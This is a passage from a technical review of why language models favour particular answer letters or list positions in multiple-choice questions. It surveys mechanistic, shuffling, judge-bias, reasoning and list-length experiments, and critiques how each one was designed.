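The bias is hard to attribute to answer keys in the training data. If C were the correct answer more often than D in those keys, a model could learn to favor C, but models trained on the same data should then share a preference. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within the Llama or Llama 2 families. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answers to each position, Llama-2-7b scored highest with them at A (66.4%) and lowest with them at D (23.4%), whereas the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions scored highest at C and lowest at A. Models also show strong biases when the options are labeled with rare symbols, which answer keys hardly ever use.

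This evidence doesn't rule out the training data as a contributor, since models of different sizes can learn different things from the same text. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from an interaction among the data's content and order, the model's size and the training settings, but they did not test this.

Another possible cause is how common a token is in general. "A" is an English word as well as a label, so a model may give it a higher probability. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this idea on tasks where the labels are words. In the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model favoured the more common word seven times, which is no better than chance. Frequency might matter more for letters than for words, but it doesn't seem to be a general explanation.

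### Components that favour a letter

Other studies look for the preference inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) add stored patterns, called value vectors, depending on the input. After the last layer, the model converts the running numbers into a score for each possible next token.

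Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, tested GPT-2, a family of early models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using only questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large chose A on 97.6% of the ARC questions, and GPT-2 Small on 54.6%. To find the components responsible, they used the "logit lens", which converts a single component's contribution into token scores as if it were the model's final output. They then looked for components whose score for "A" was well above their score for the correct letter.

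In each model, they found a few value vectors in the later layers that did so. One such vector in GPT-2 Large converts to "A" and "An", and one in GPT-2 Medium to "a", "an", "another" and "A". These vectors are the same whatever the prompt contains, so they are fairly direct evidence of a preference for the token itself. They also suggest a link with the English article, at least in GPT-2. Some attention heads also contributed by attending more to "A" than to the correct letter, but this is weaker evidence for label bias because A was always in the first slot.

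Li and Gao then edited the value vectors. With $\mathbf{u}_A$ as the direction that raises the score of "A" and $\mathbf{u}_c$ as the direction for the correct letter, the edit was

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}_A + 8\,\mathbf{u}_c.$$

On held-out ARC questions where the model had wrongly chosen A, the edit raised accuracy to 96.7% for GPT-2 Large and 60.4% for GPT-2 Medium. However, the edit pushes the model towards the correct letter as well as away from A, so it may be supplying the answer. The result shows that a single vector can control which letter the model outputs, but not that the model would have answered correctly without the bias. Swapping the attention given to "A" and to the correct letter worked well in only one model on one dataset.

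In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) found that changing only the labels, for example from A/B/C/D to i/ii/iii/iv, could shift accuracy by about 10 percentage points. They measured the causal effect of the model's internal components on this shift and traced the shift to a small number of attention heads. The heads with the largest effects tended to attend only to the symbols, while those with smaller effects spread their attention over the question and the options. Adjusting the heads' activity, more strongly for those with larger effects, reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

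A model could do worse with Roman numerals than with letters and still choose i, ii, iii and iv equally often, so a difference in accuracy between symbol sets doesn't show a preference within a set. One reason for such differences may be that some symbols are harder to tell apart. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, in models that process both images and text, certain attention heads copy the chosen label into the answer. Accuracy was higher with symbol sets for which these heads singled out one label more clearly, with a correlation of 0.93 on both datasets.

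Difficulty connecting a symbol with its option could also allow a label preference to affect a model's answers. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) proposed this explanation for models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, and supported it with a correlation between symbol-binding ability and selection bias. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, since a strong preference for A would also make a model look bad at binding.

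Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined when this connection takes place in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the winning option from a model's internal numbers. Then they reassigned the letters at random while keeping the option texts in order, much as in the 2023 shuffling experiment. Right after the last option, the probes could still predict the winner's slot from the middle layers, but not its new letter. They could predict the letter only from the late layers, at the point where the model was about to answer.

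The two models thus seem to choose an option and then look up its letter. Position bias could affect the choice and label bias the lookup, so the same model could have both.

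## Experiments that move the label and the position separately

An ordinary shuffle gives an option a new letter and a new slot at the same time. In October 2026, Teng and colleagues published a test that changes only one of the two. They drew one random order for the options of each question and built three versions of the prompt from it. For the question about renewable energy, the versions could look like this:

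| Line | Original | Letters only | Slots only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Coal | C. Coal | B. Solar power | A. Solar power |
| 2 | B. Solar power | A. Solar power | D. Oil | B. Oil |
| 3 | C. Natural gas | D. Natural gas | A. Coal | C. Coal |
| 4 | D. Oil | B. Oil | C. Natural gas | D. Natural gas |

In the letters-only version, each option stays in its place but takes the letter that the full shuffle would give it. In the slots-only version, each option moves to its new place and keeps its old letter. Teng and colleagues counted how often the model's choice, identified by its content, differed from its choice in the original layout. They used 2,521 questions with 2 to 20 options, in five sets, and averaged the results over the sets. The table gives the share of answers that changed, in per cent:

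| Change | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma after training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 9.1 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Slots only | 12.0 | 22.7 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Full shuffle | 11.9 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

Before training, moving the options changed more answers than relabelling them, by 2.9 percentage points for Gemma and 8.7 for Qwen. Teng and colleagues conclude that the dependence on order comes mainly from position. Relabelling alone still changed about one answer in eleven for Gemma and one in seven for Qwen.

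The right-hand columns show the same models after fine-tuning on about 9,100 questions with randomly ordered options. Neither the letter nor the slot predicts the correct answer in this training, so a model should learn to ignore both. Both effects shrank, but changing the slots still changed more answers than changing the letters did. This comparison is rough because the slots-only and full-shuffle figures come from three passes through the training data, while the paper does not report how many passes were used for the letters-only figures.

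Both partial changes also put the letters out of alphabetical order, which the full shuffle does not. Some answers may therefore have changed because of the odd layout rather than the new letter or slot. This could explain why moving only the slots changed more of Qwen's answers than the full shuffle did, even though the full shuffle moves the options just as far and also changes their letters. Gemma shows a similar gap after training (8.4% against 5.6%), and its training prompts always listed the letters in order. The odd layout probably inflates both partial figures, so it doesn't obviously favour either explanation. Comparing two prompts that both have their letters out of order and differ only in the slots would avoid the problem.

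An older model gave a more mixed result in a similar experiment. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) measured how often Llama 2 7B changed its answers to MMLU questions when only the labels changed, only the order changed, or both did:

| MMLU subject | Labels only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual physics | 50.2% | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Clinical knowledge | 63.8% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
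| Elementary mathematics | 62.4% | 55.3% | 84.1% |
| College physics | 68.6% | 47.1% | 80.4% |

Order mattered more in the first two subjects, and labels mattered more in the last two. But the model answered only about 17% of the college physics questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer can rely on little besides the layout, so these figures reflect how it guesses more than how it chooses when it has some knowledge.

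### Questions made of random words

Nowak and colleagues built a test, NonsenseQA, in which knowledge can't help a model answer. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words, with four options of one to six random words each. They picked the "correct" option at random, so a model should be right 25% of the time.

The 13 open models that Nowak and colleagues tested did much better than that when the options had letters and the model had to answer with a letter. None averaged below 40%, and GPT-OSS-20B reached 95.4%. They did better because of the five solved examples that came before each question. In the answer-moving test, Nowak and colleagues put the correct answers to the examples in the same slot as the correct answer to the real question. If that was slot C, the answer to all five examples was also C, and a model could score 100% by copying the pattern. GPT-OSS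 referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning, while other models, such as Qwen3-8B, used the pattern without mentioning it.

A fixed preference for a letter or slot could not have produced such high averages. A model that always picks A scores 100% when the correct answers are at A and 0% in the three other placements, for an average of 25%. On meaningless questions, an average above 25% therefore indicates copying, while differences between placements can reveal a preference. The table gives both for five of the models, in per cent:

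| Model | Letters, answer by letter: average | Lowest to highest | Dashes, answer in words: average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4 | 92.4 to 97.3 | 54.0 | 49.3 to 62.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2 | 92.9 to 99.4 | 49.0 | 28.6 to 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 43.3 to 84.1 | 33.3 | 25.6 to 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.6 | 34.4 to 84.7 | 29.4 | 26.9 to 31.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4 | 33.4 to 62.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 to 39.8 |

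The paper's appendix reports accuracy of around 25% when the correct answers are in their original, random positions, but its results table lists 34% to 99% for the original order. Scores near 99% are not plausible on meaningless questions with randomly placed answers, so the table's original-order column probably contains results for one of the fixed placements.

The right-hand columns come from the method that Nowak and colleagues recommend. They also tested each of its two changes by itself:

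| Prompt | Answer by letter | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | no model averages below 40% | 6 of 13 models average close to 25% |
| Dashes | lower than with letters, but some models stay high | 8 of 13 models average close to 25% |

The answer format mattered more than the label. With letter answers, the five examples all end in the same token, which is an easy pattern to continue. With answers in words, they end in five different phrases, and the pattern appears only when each phrase is matched to its line in its list. The experiment therefore shows that asking for letters encourages copying, not that models have a standing preference for certain letters.

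The results with dashes in place of distinct labels do provide evidence of position bias. Gemma-3-27B averaged 26.8%, so it hardly copied at all, yet its accuracy ranged from 19.0% to 39.8% depending on the placement. On 1,000 questions, chance would typically move each figure by only one or two points. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct position bias and suggest that this bias may keep some models above 25%. But a fixed position preference alone would leave the average at 25%, so those models must also have picked up something from the examples.

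### The effect of the examples on real questions

The examples also affected results on real benchmarks. Nowak and colleagues ran the answer-moving test on CommonsenseQA twice, once moving the examples' answers along with the real one and once leaving the examples unchanged. With letters, the gap between a model's best and worst run averaged 10.7 points when the examples' answers moved and 7.5 when they didn't. For Nemotron-3-Nano, leaving the examples unchanged reduced the gap from 30.5 to 7.1 points. With dashes and answers in words, the average gap was about 3.5 points in both cases.

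Some of the apparent position bias in the lettered prompts therefore came from the examples. But even when the examples did not move, the gap with dashes and answers in words was about half the size it was with letters, so the labels or the answer format must also have contributed. Part of the remaining 3.5 points is chance, because the models sampled their replies and could answer the same prompt differently.

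In another comparison on CommonsenseQA, the model always answered in words, and only the marks in front of the options varied. Accuracy was steadier with identical marks than with distinct ones such as letters or numbers. So a label can influence the choice even when the model doesn't have to produce it, perhaps because the model uses labels in its reasoning before writing out the answer.

Across the five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between placements was on average about a third as large with dashes and answers in words as with letters. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, the variance was practically the same. Most models did best with the original order with either method. Nowak and colleagues take this as a sign of strong position bias, but the examples' answers also moved in these runs, which makes the cause harder to identify.

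### Reversed numbers in long lists

*Overwhelmed by Choice* tested much longer lists, with up to 160 numbered options in the main experiments, and the models answered with a number. The correct options were spread evenly over the list, but the models increasingly chose early options as the list grew. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. An unbiased model would do so about 20% of the time.

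In a numbered list, early options also have small numbers. A model could favour small numbers because they are more common in text, or because people often use "1" for the best item. To test this, the researchers reversed the numbers, so that a list of 160 options began with 160 and ended with 1. If the models preferred small numbers, their choices would now shift towards the end of the list. The models continued to favour the beginning in the medical task and in two others, finding the passage relevant to a question and classifying scientific papers.

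Reversing the numbers does not completely separate label from position, since each number still goes with one position. A preference for large numbers would also favour the start of the reversed list. But labels alone could explain both results only if the model favoured small numbers in one layout and large numbers in the other, so position is a much simpler explanation. A weaker number preference could still exist alongside it, and random numbering would be needed to measure it.

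### Removing the labels

Several other studies removed the labels to see whether order still mattered. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) did this in two steps with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text, on 191 questions about details in pictures. At first, the options had letters and the model answered with a letter. The study then kept the letters but scored the text of each option. Finally, it removed the letters and still scored the text, so this last step changed only the labels. The model remained sensitive to order without the labels, as did models from the Qwen and InternVL families.

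In this experiment, the correct answer stayed in the same slot while the other options changed places. A simple preference for that slot could not explain a change in accuracy, because it would always help the correct option equally, so the order of the wrong options must have mattered too. A test that moves the answer by swapping only two options could miss part of this effect.

*Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that take audio as input. It used 933 questions about recordings, both in writing and in a version where a synthetic voice reads out the question and options. Removing the letters lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy fell from 73.96% to 69.02% on the written questions and from 71.92% to 58.20% on the spoken ones. Removing the letters did not reliably reduce bias. The choice Kullback–Leibler divergence, which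 compares the distribution of chosen slots with that of correct slots, rose in five comparisons and fell in three.

Many of these divergences are tiny. With 933 questions, chance alone can produce a value of about 0.002, so Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's change from 0.0017 to 0.0014 on the written questions means little. Phi-4-multimodal's change on the spoken questions, from 0.008 to 0.073, is much larger. Its accuracy also fell from 53.1% to 39.4%, so it may have relied more on order because it had more trouble following the options without labels. Labels can help a model keep track of a list, especially one it hears, so removing them may increase position bias.

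Hanna and Feng's results also suggest that removing labels is not enough. According to the summary in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), two strategies without labels did not reliably improve accuracy, but cyclic averaging, in which the model answers the question once for each rotation of the options, often did. However, accuracy is only an indirect measure of bias.

### Writing questions without labels

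Slots also matter when a model writes the options itself. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models to write multiple-choice questions on school subjects and to say which option was correct. With lettered options, the Llama models most often put the correct answer at A, the Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and the Gemini models at B or C. Few models used D much. The researchers then removed the letters and asked for four options and the text of the correct one. The table shows how often the correct answer came first:

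| Model | With letters | Without letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Without letters, nine of the ten models put the correct answer first significantly more often. Across all ten, the odds that the correct answer came first were 76% higher without letters. The exception, Gemini-2.5-Flash, put 48.5% of its correct answers third. Tang and colleagues suggest that letters give models a cue for spreading the correct answers over the list.

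The result shows that a slot preference can exist without labels, but it is weak evidence about what a model would choose from a list of search results, because writing a list is a different task from choosing from one. Someone writing a question may put down the correct answer first and then invent the wrong ones, and a model trained on human writing could do the same.

Where the model puts the correct answer also seems to depend partly on processes that begin before it writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that predicted the correct answer's slot better than chance from the model's activations on the question text. They also altered these activations in Llama-3.2-3B for 200 questions where the model had put the answer at A. The most effective setting moved 22% of the answers to B, compared with 8–10% for random changes of the same strength. Some of the alterations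 also changed the question or made it incoherent, so they did not affect position alone.

### Why slots could matter without labels

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. If a list of four energy sources starts with "Coal" and ends with "Oil", the model processes "Coal" without any information about the other three, but it can use information about all the earlier options when it processes "Oil". An option's position therefore affects how the model processes it, even if the options have no labels.

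In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), Xinyi Wu and colleagues at MIT show mathematically that this rule favours early positions, and more strongly in models with more layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, and the next layer passes the mixture on. An early option can therefore influence the answer both directly and through every option after it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the same asymmetry as a network of one-way connections, in which only the first token can reach all the others.

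A small calculation shows how the effect builds up. Treat each of $K$ options as one token, read the answer at the last one, and let every token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. If $w_i^{(\ell)}$ is the share of the answer that comes from option $i$ after $\ell$ layers, then

$$w_i^{(1)}=\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w_i^{(\ell+1)}=\sum_{j=i}^{K}\frac{w_j^{(\ell)}}{j}.$$

With four options, the shares are:

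| Layers | First option | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Real models are much less lopsided. They attend to tokens based on content, and each token also carries its own information forward from layer to layer. A larger share of influence doesn't necessarily make an option more likely to be chosen, since the option's information could count against it.

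Position encoding, the part of a model that represents where tokens are in the text, can favor later options. Common versions give more weight to nearby tokens, and the last options are nearest to the point where the model answers. Wu and colleagues find that this partly offsets the advantage of early positions, although the offset weakens as layers are added. In their retrieval experiments, accuracy was highest when the correct answer was at the beginning, lowest in the middle and somewhat better again near the end, according to MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*. Training data can also contribute to position bias, for example if important information tends to come first in the texts a model learns from.

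This account explains a preference for the start or end of a list better than a preference for the middle. By itself, it does not explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash puts its correct answers third, or why models with similar designs favour different positions. Training probably accounts for some of these differences.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* also found that attention did not match the models' choices. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini attended more to later options, but both chose mostly from the beginning. The mismatch also appeared with other list lengths and datasets, so these models do not simply pick whatever they attend to most.

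The finding is less of a problem for Wu and colleagues' account, in which influence accumulates over many layers. In the calculation above, the last token attends equally to all four options in every layer, yet the first option ends up with most of the influence. Evenly spread attention in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore compatible with an advantage for early options. But neither study shows that this mechanism produces the models' choices. To show this, researchers would have to change how information flows between the options and check whether the preference for early options disappears.

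*Overwhelmed by Choice* also reports an experiment in which the researchers found the wrong option that the model rated highest, then inserted the correct option at different places in the list. The later the correct option appeared, the less probability it received and the more often the model still chose that wrong option. This fits the idea that early options have a lasting advantage, but it doesn't show which part of the model creates the advantage.

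### Disagreements with the 2023 result

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, still lists the choice between label and position as a contested question. The experiments are hard to compare because they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, shuffled letters | letter of each option | answer by letter | uneven recall across letters remained |
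| Zheng and colleagues, no letters | letters and answer format | questions | recall spread fell on average |
| Teng and colleagues, letters only | letter of each option, alphabetical order | slot, answer by letter | 9.1% and 14.0% of answers changed |
| Teng and colleagues, slots only | slot of each option, alphabetical order | letter of each option, answer by letter | 12.0% and 22.7% of answers changed |
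| *Unveiling Selection Biases* | labels, order or both | model and questions | larger effect depended on the subject |
| Nowak and colleagues | labels and answer format, separately and together | random-word questions, examples in the prompt | answer format mattered more than labels |
| *Overwhelmed by Choice* | direction of the numbering | answer by number | early slots remained the favourites |
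| *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* | answer format, then labels | slot of the correct answer | order still mattered without labels |
| Lin and colleagues | letters and answer format | questions | accuracy fell, bias did not reliably fall |
| Tang and colleagues | letters and answer format | question-writing task | first slot gained in nine of ten models |

The shuffled-letter results of Zheng and colleagues and of Teng and colleagues differ partly because the first study measured recall spread and the second counted changed answers. Both results can be right, since a model could clearly prefer the letter A on average and still change more answers when its options move.

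The 2023 ablation changed the answer format as well as removing the letters, which explains part of the disagreement over removing letters. The NonsenseQA results suggest that the format can matter more than the letters, although they mainly measure how easily models copy examples. Copying cannot explain the ablation's result, because its prompts contained no examples.

The studies also differ in list length. The 2023 questions had four or five options, whereas *Overwhelmed by Choice* found its strongest preference for early slots in lists of 160. The models differ too, but their age alone does not fully explain the results, because Llama 2 7B already changed many answers when only the order changed.

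The 2023 result for gpt-3.5-turbo is the hardest to explain by position. The model's recall spread across letters barely changed when the letters no longer followed the slots. None of the later experiments tested gpt-3.5-turbo, so it could have a strong label bias even if position has the larger effect in Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. To compare the two biases on the same scale, a study would need to assign letters to slots at random and report recall spread by letter and by slot from the same run.

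## What makes the bias larger or smaller

A preference for a slot or a label changes an answer only when the options are close in value. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives the example of a model that values one option at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. The option listed first then wins, whichever it is. If the better option were worth 5.3, it would win in either order with the same bonus. With a difference in value $d$ and a bonus $b$, order decides the answer only if $|d| < b$.

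Measured bias can therefore fall because the preference weakens or because the model gets better at telling the options apart. Most of the experiments below don't distinguish the two. In many of them, the letters also appear in order, so the results combine label bias with position bias.

### Model size

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* ran the answer-moving test on about 14,000 MMLU questions with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The prompt asked either for a letter straight away or for step-by-step reasoning first, with or without five solved examples. The table gives the largest gap in accuracy between slots, in percentage points:

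| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

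The paper concludes that larger models have much less bias, but its figures support this mainly for the step from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the four prompts, the gap falls from 20.7 to 5.4 points over that step, and the larger models all average between 3.8 and 8.2. For direct answers, the gap is larger for Qwen3-235B than for Qwen3-8B, and larger for DeepSeek-V4 than for the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2.

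The five solved examples sometimes affected the gap more than model size did. They raised it from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five answers cannot be spread evenly over four letters, so any set of five uses some letters more often than others, and a different set might have produced different gaps.

Liu and colleagues also found only a modest benefit from size across ten decision models. In the worst case, Mammoth (27 billion parameters) lost only about 3 points less accuracy than d3-nano (2.2 billion) on the ten-option MMLU-Pro questions and on web navigation. Models of similar size could differ more. Over seven datasets, reordering a list changed the answer 5.9% of the time for d3-mini (4.5 billion parameters) and 17.7% for Kev 4B. Training method may therefore matter more than size, at least in this size range.

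Judges, which are models that grade other models' responses, show a similar mixture. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models choose the better of two responses, showing each pair in both orders. They measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Frontier models generally did better than small, cheap ones, but there were clear exceptions:

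| Judge | Released | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 |

GPT-5.4 was more biased than both its own small version and a model almost two years older. Qwen3 8B had the largest bias of all the models, even though it almost always gave the same verdict when it received the same pair in the same order.

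### Language

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the test in four more languages, using 1,425 questions in each and the step-by-step prompt without examples. The gaps were:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
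| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Every model's average gap was larger in the other four languages than in English. With this many questions, chance could explain differences of a point or two, but not GPT-5.2's 20.8 points in Chinese.

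Weaker language skills could explain a general increase, because a model that understands the question less well is less sure of the answer. They don't explain the isolated spikes. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to understand Chinese so much worse than Arabic, and Qwen3-32B has a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic but less than 4 in the other languages. The study scored answers by exact match with the correct letter, so the models may sometimes have written their answers in an unexpected form, which would create a false gap if it happened more with some letters than with others. The paper does not investigate the spikes, but a flip rate based on the full replies would help explain them.

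### Step-by-step reasoning

Telling the models to think step by step, without giving them examples, reduced the English gap for six of the eight. Qwen3-235B's fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points. The instruction made no difference for GPT-5.2 and raised the gap slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even where the gap shrank, many individual answers may still depend on the order of the options, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B in Hanna and Feng's experiment.

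The paper also tested thinking mode, in which a model trained to reason at length does so before it answers, and concluded that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias". That conclusion is based on two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 performed more evenly across answer positions with thinking mode on. DeepSeek-V4 was already so even without thinking mode that there was little to improve, and its accuracy fell with thinking mode on. The result is good evidence that thinking reduced the average bias of DeepSeek-V3.2, but it is limited evidence about thinking models in general.

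The judge audit by Norman and colleagues shows that bias persists in recent models that answer directly, but it does not test whether reasoning reduces the bias. They predicted a bias below 5 points for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 because these models can reason at length. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, with 3.8 points. However, they had switched reasoning off in all three models, partly so that it would not use up the space for the verdict.

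Other studies did test judges that reason. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose between summaries of the same news article, in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b, reasoning at medium effort, had the lowest flip rate they measured, which was still 24%. Some of those flips may be ordinary variation, since this model can change its verdict when given the identical request again. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that earlier reasoning models were still biased as judges and tended to prefer the later position.

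Longer reasoning can also go together with more bias. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) compared questions within each of thirteen reasoning set-ups, including two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In twelve set-ups, position bias was greater on the questions where the model reasoned for longer. According to NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias*, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41 after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty, so hard questions might still cause both the longer reasoning and the bias.

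The researchers tried to rule this out by cutting the reasoning off at different points and having the model continue from there. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of continuations that shifted to the option in the favoured position rose from 16% at the earliest cuts to 32% at the latest. This suggests the preference builds up during the reasoning. But a later cut also keeps more of the earlier reasoning, including any option the model was already leaning towards, so further thinking may not create the preference.

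These findings are compatible with the DeepSeek-V3.2 result, because they compare questions within the same mode, while that result compares a model with and without thinking. Thinking could reduce bias overall even if the longest chains of reasoning remain the most biased. The full DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern, with a bias score of only 0.019 over all questions but 0.071 in the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

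Reasoning may also help less when no answer is correct. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated four models' attitudes to risk from their choices, along with a position bias for which zero means none:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

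The bias grew in all four models and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. On an exam question, a model can work out the correct answer by reasoning, whatever the order of the options, but a choice that depends on taste has no correct answer, so the model may construct reasons for the option it already favours. All four models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

### The number of options

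Longer lists generally make answers more dependent on order. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose from between 2 and 20 lettered options, always including the correct one. With two options, shuffling them once changed 4.7% of its answers about the purpose of bank customers' messages and 5.3% about the topic of newsgroup posts. With 20 options, the figures were 17.0% and 18.7%.

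The number of options is not the only influence, as the results for different datasets show. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after one shuffle:

| Model | Bank messages, 20 options | Newsgroup posts, 20 options | Typed Decisions, 4 or 5 options | MMLU-Pro, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
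| Mercury Decide | 3.7 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.9 | 6.7 | 18.7 | 27.7 |

For all five models, reordering the options changed more answers on MMLU-Pro than on the two datasets with twice as many options. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, was three times as sensitive to order with four or five options as when choosing among 20 kinds of bank message. It always gave the same answer to identical requests, so the reordering caused its changes. Huang and colleagues tested it without written reasoning, so the result doesn't show how GPT-6 models behave when they reason first.

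Liu and colleagues report a much steeper decline in worst-case accuracy. They had OpenAI's Decisions API, a commercial decision model, sort requests to a digital assistant by purpose. Its worst-case accuracy fell from 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options to 44.2% with 151.

Part of this decline comes from the measure. The researchers test as many orders as there are options, so an answer must stay correct in 4 orders in one case and 151 in the other. If each order independently had a 0.56% chance of making a correct answer wrong, 97.8% of the answers would stay correct in all 4 orders and 43% in all 151. Constant sensitivity to order would then produce about the reported drop. But errors probably cluster on the same difficult questions, in which case constant sensitivity would produce a smaller drop, so sensitivity probably grew too.

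The number of orders explains much less for Intern-Decision 4B. On another dataset of this kind, the model kept 96.8% of its average accuracy when there were 4 options. With 60 options, it kept only 7.5%, although the same calculation predicts 61%.

Small effects also add up when an agent makes one choice after another. On web tasks with at least five steps, Mammoth 27B's worst-case success was 88.8% of its average after the first step and 53.8% after the fifth. Losing the same proportion at each step would leave 55%, so the sensitivity of each choice seems to have stayed about the same. By the tenth step, reordering the options had changed the path taken by nine of the ten models more than half the time.

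*Overwhelmed by Choice* measured ordinary accuracy on still longer lists. When the number of passages to choose from rose from 5 to 160, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% on medical diagnosis with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Asking models to reason, criticise their first answer or compare options in pairs sometimes helped, but accuracy still fell as the list grew.

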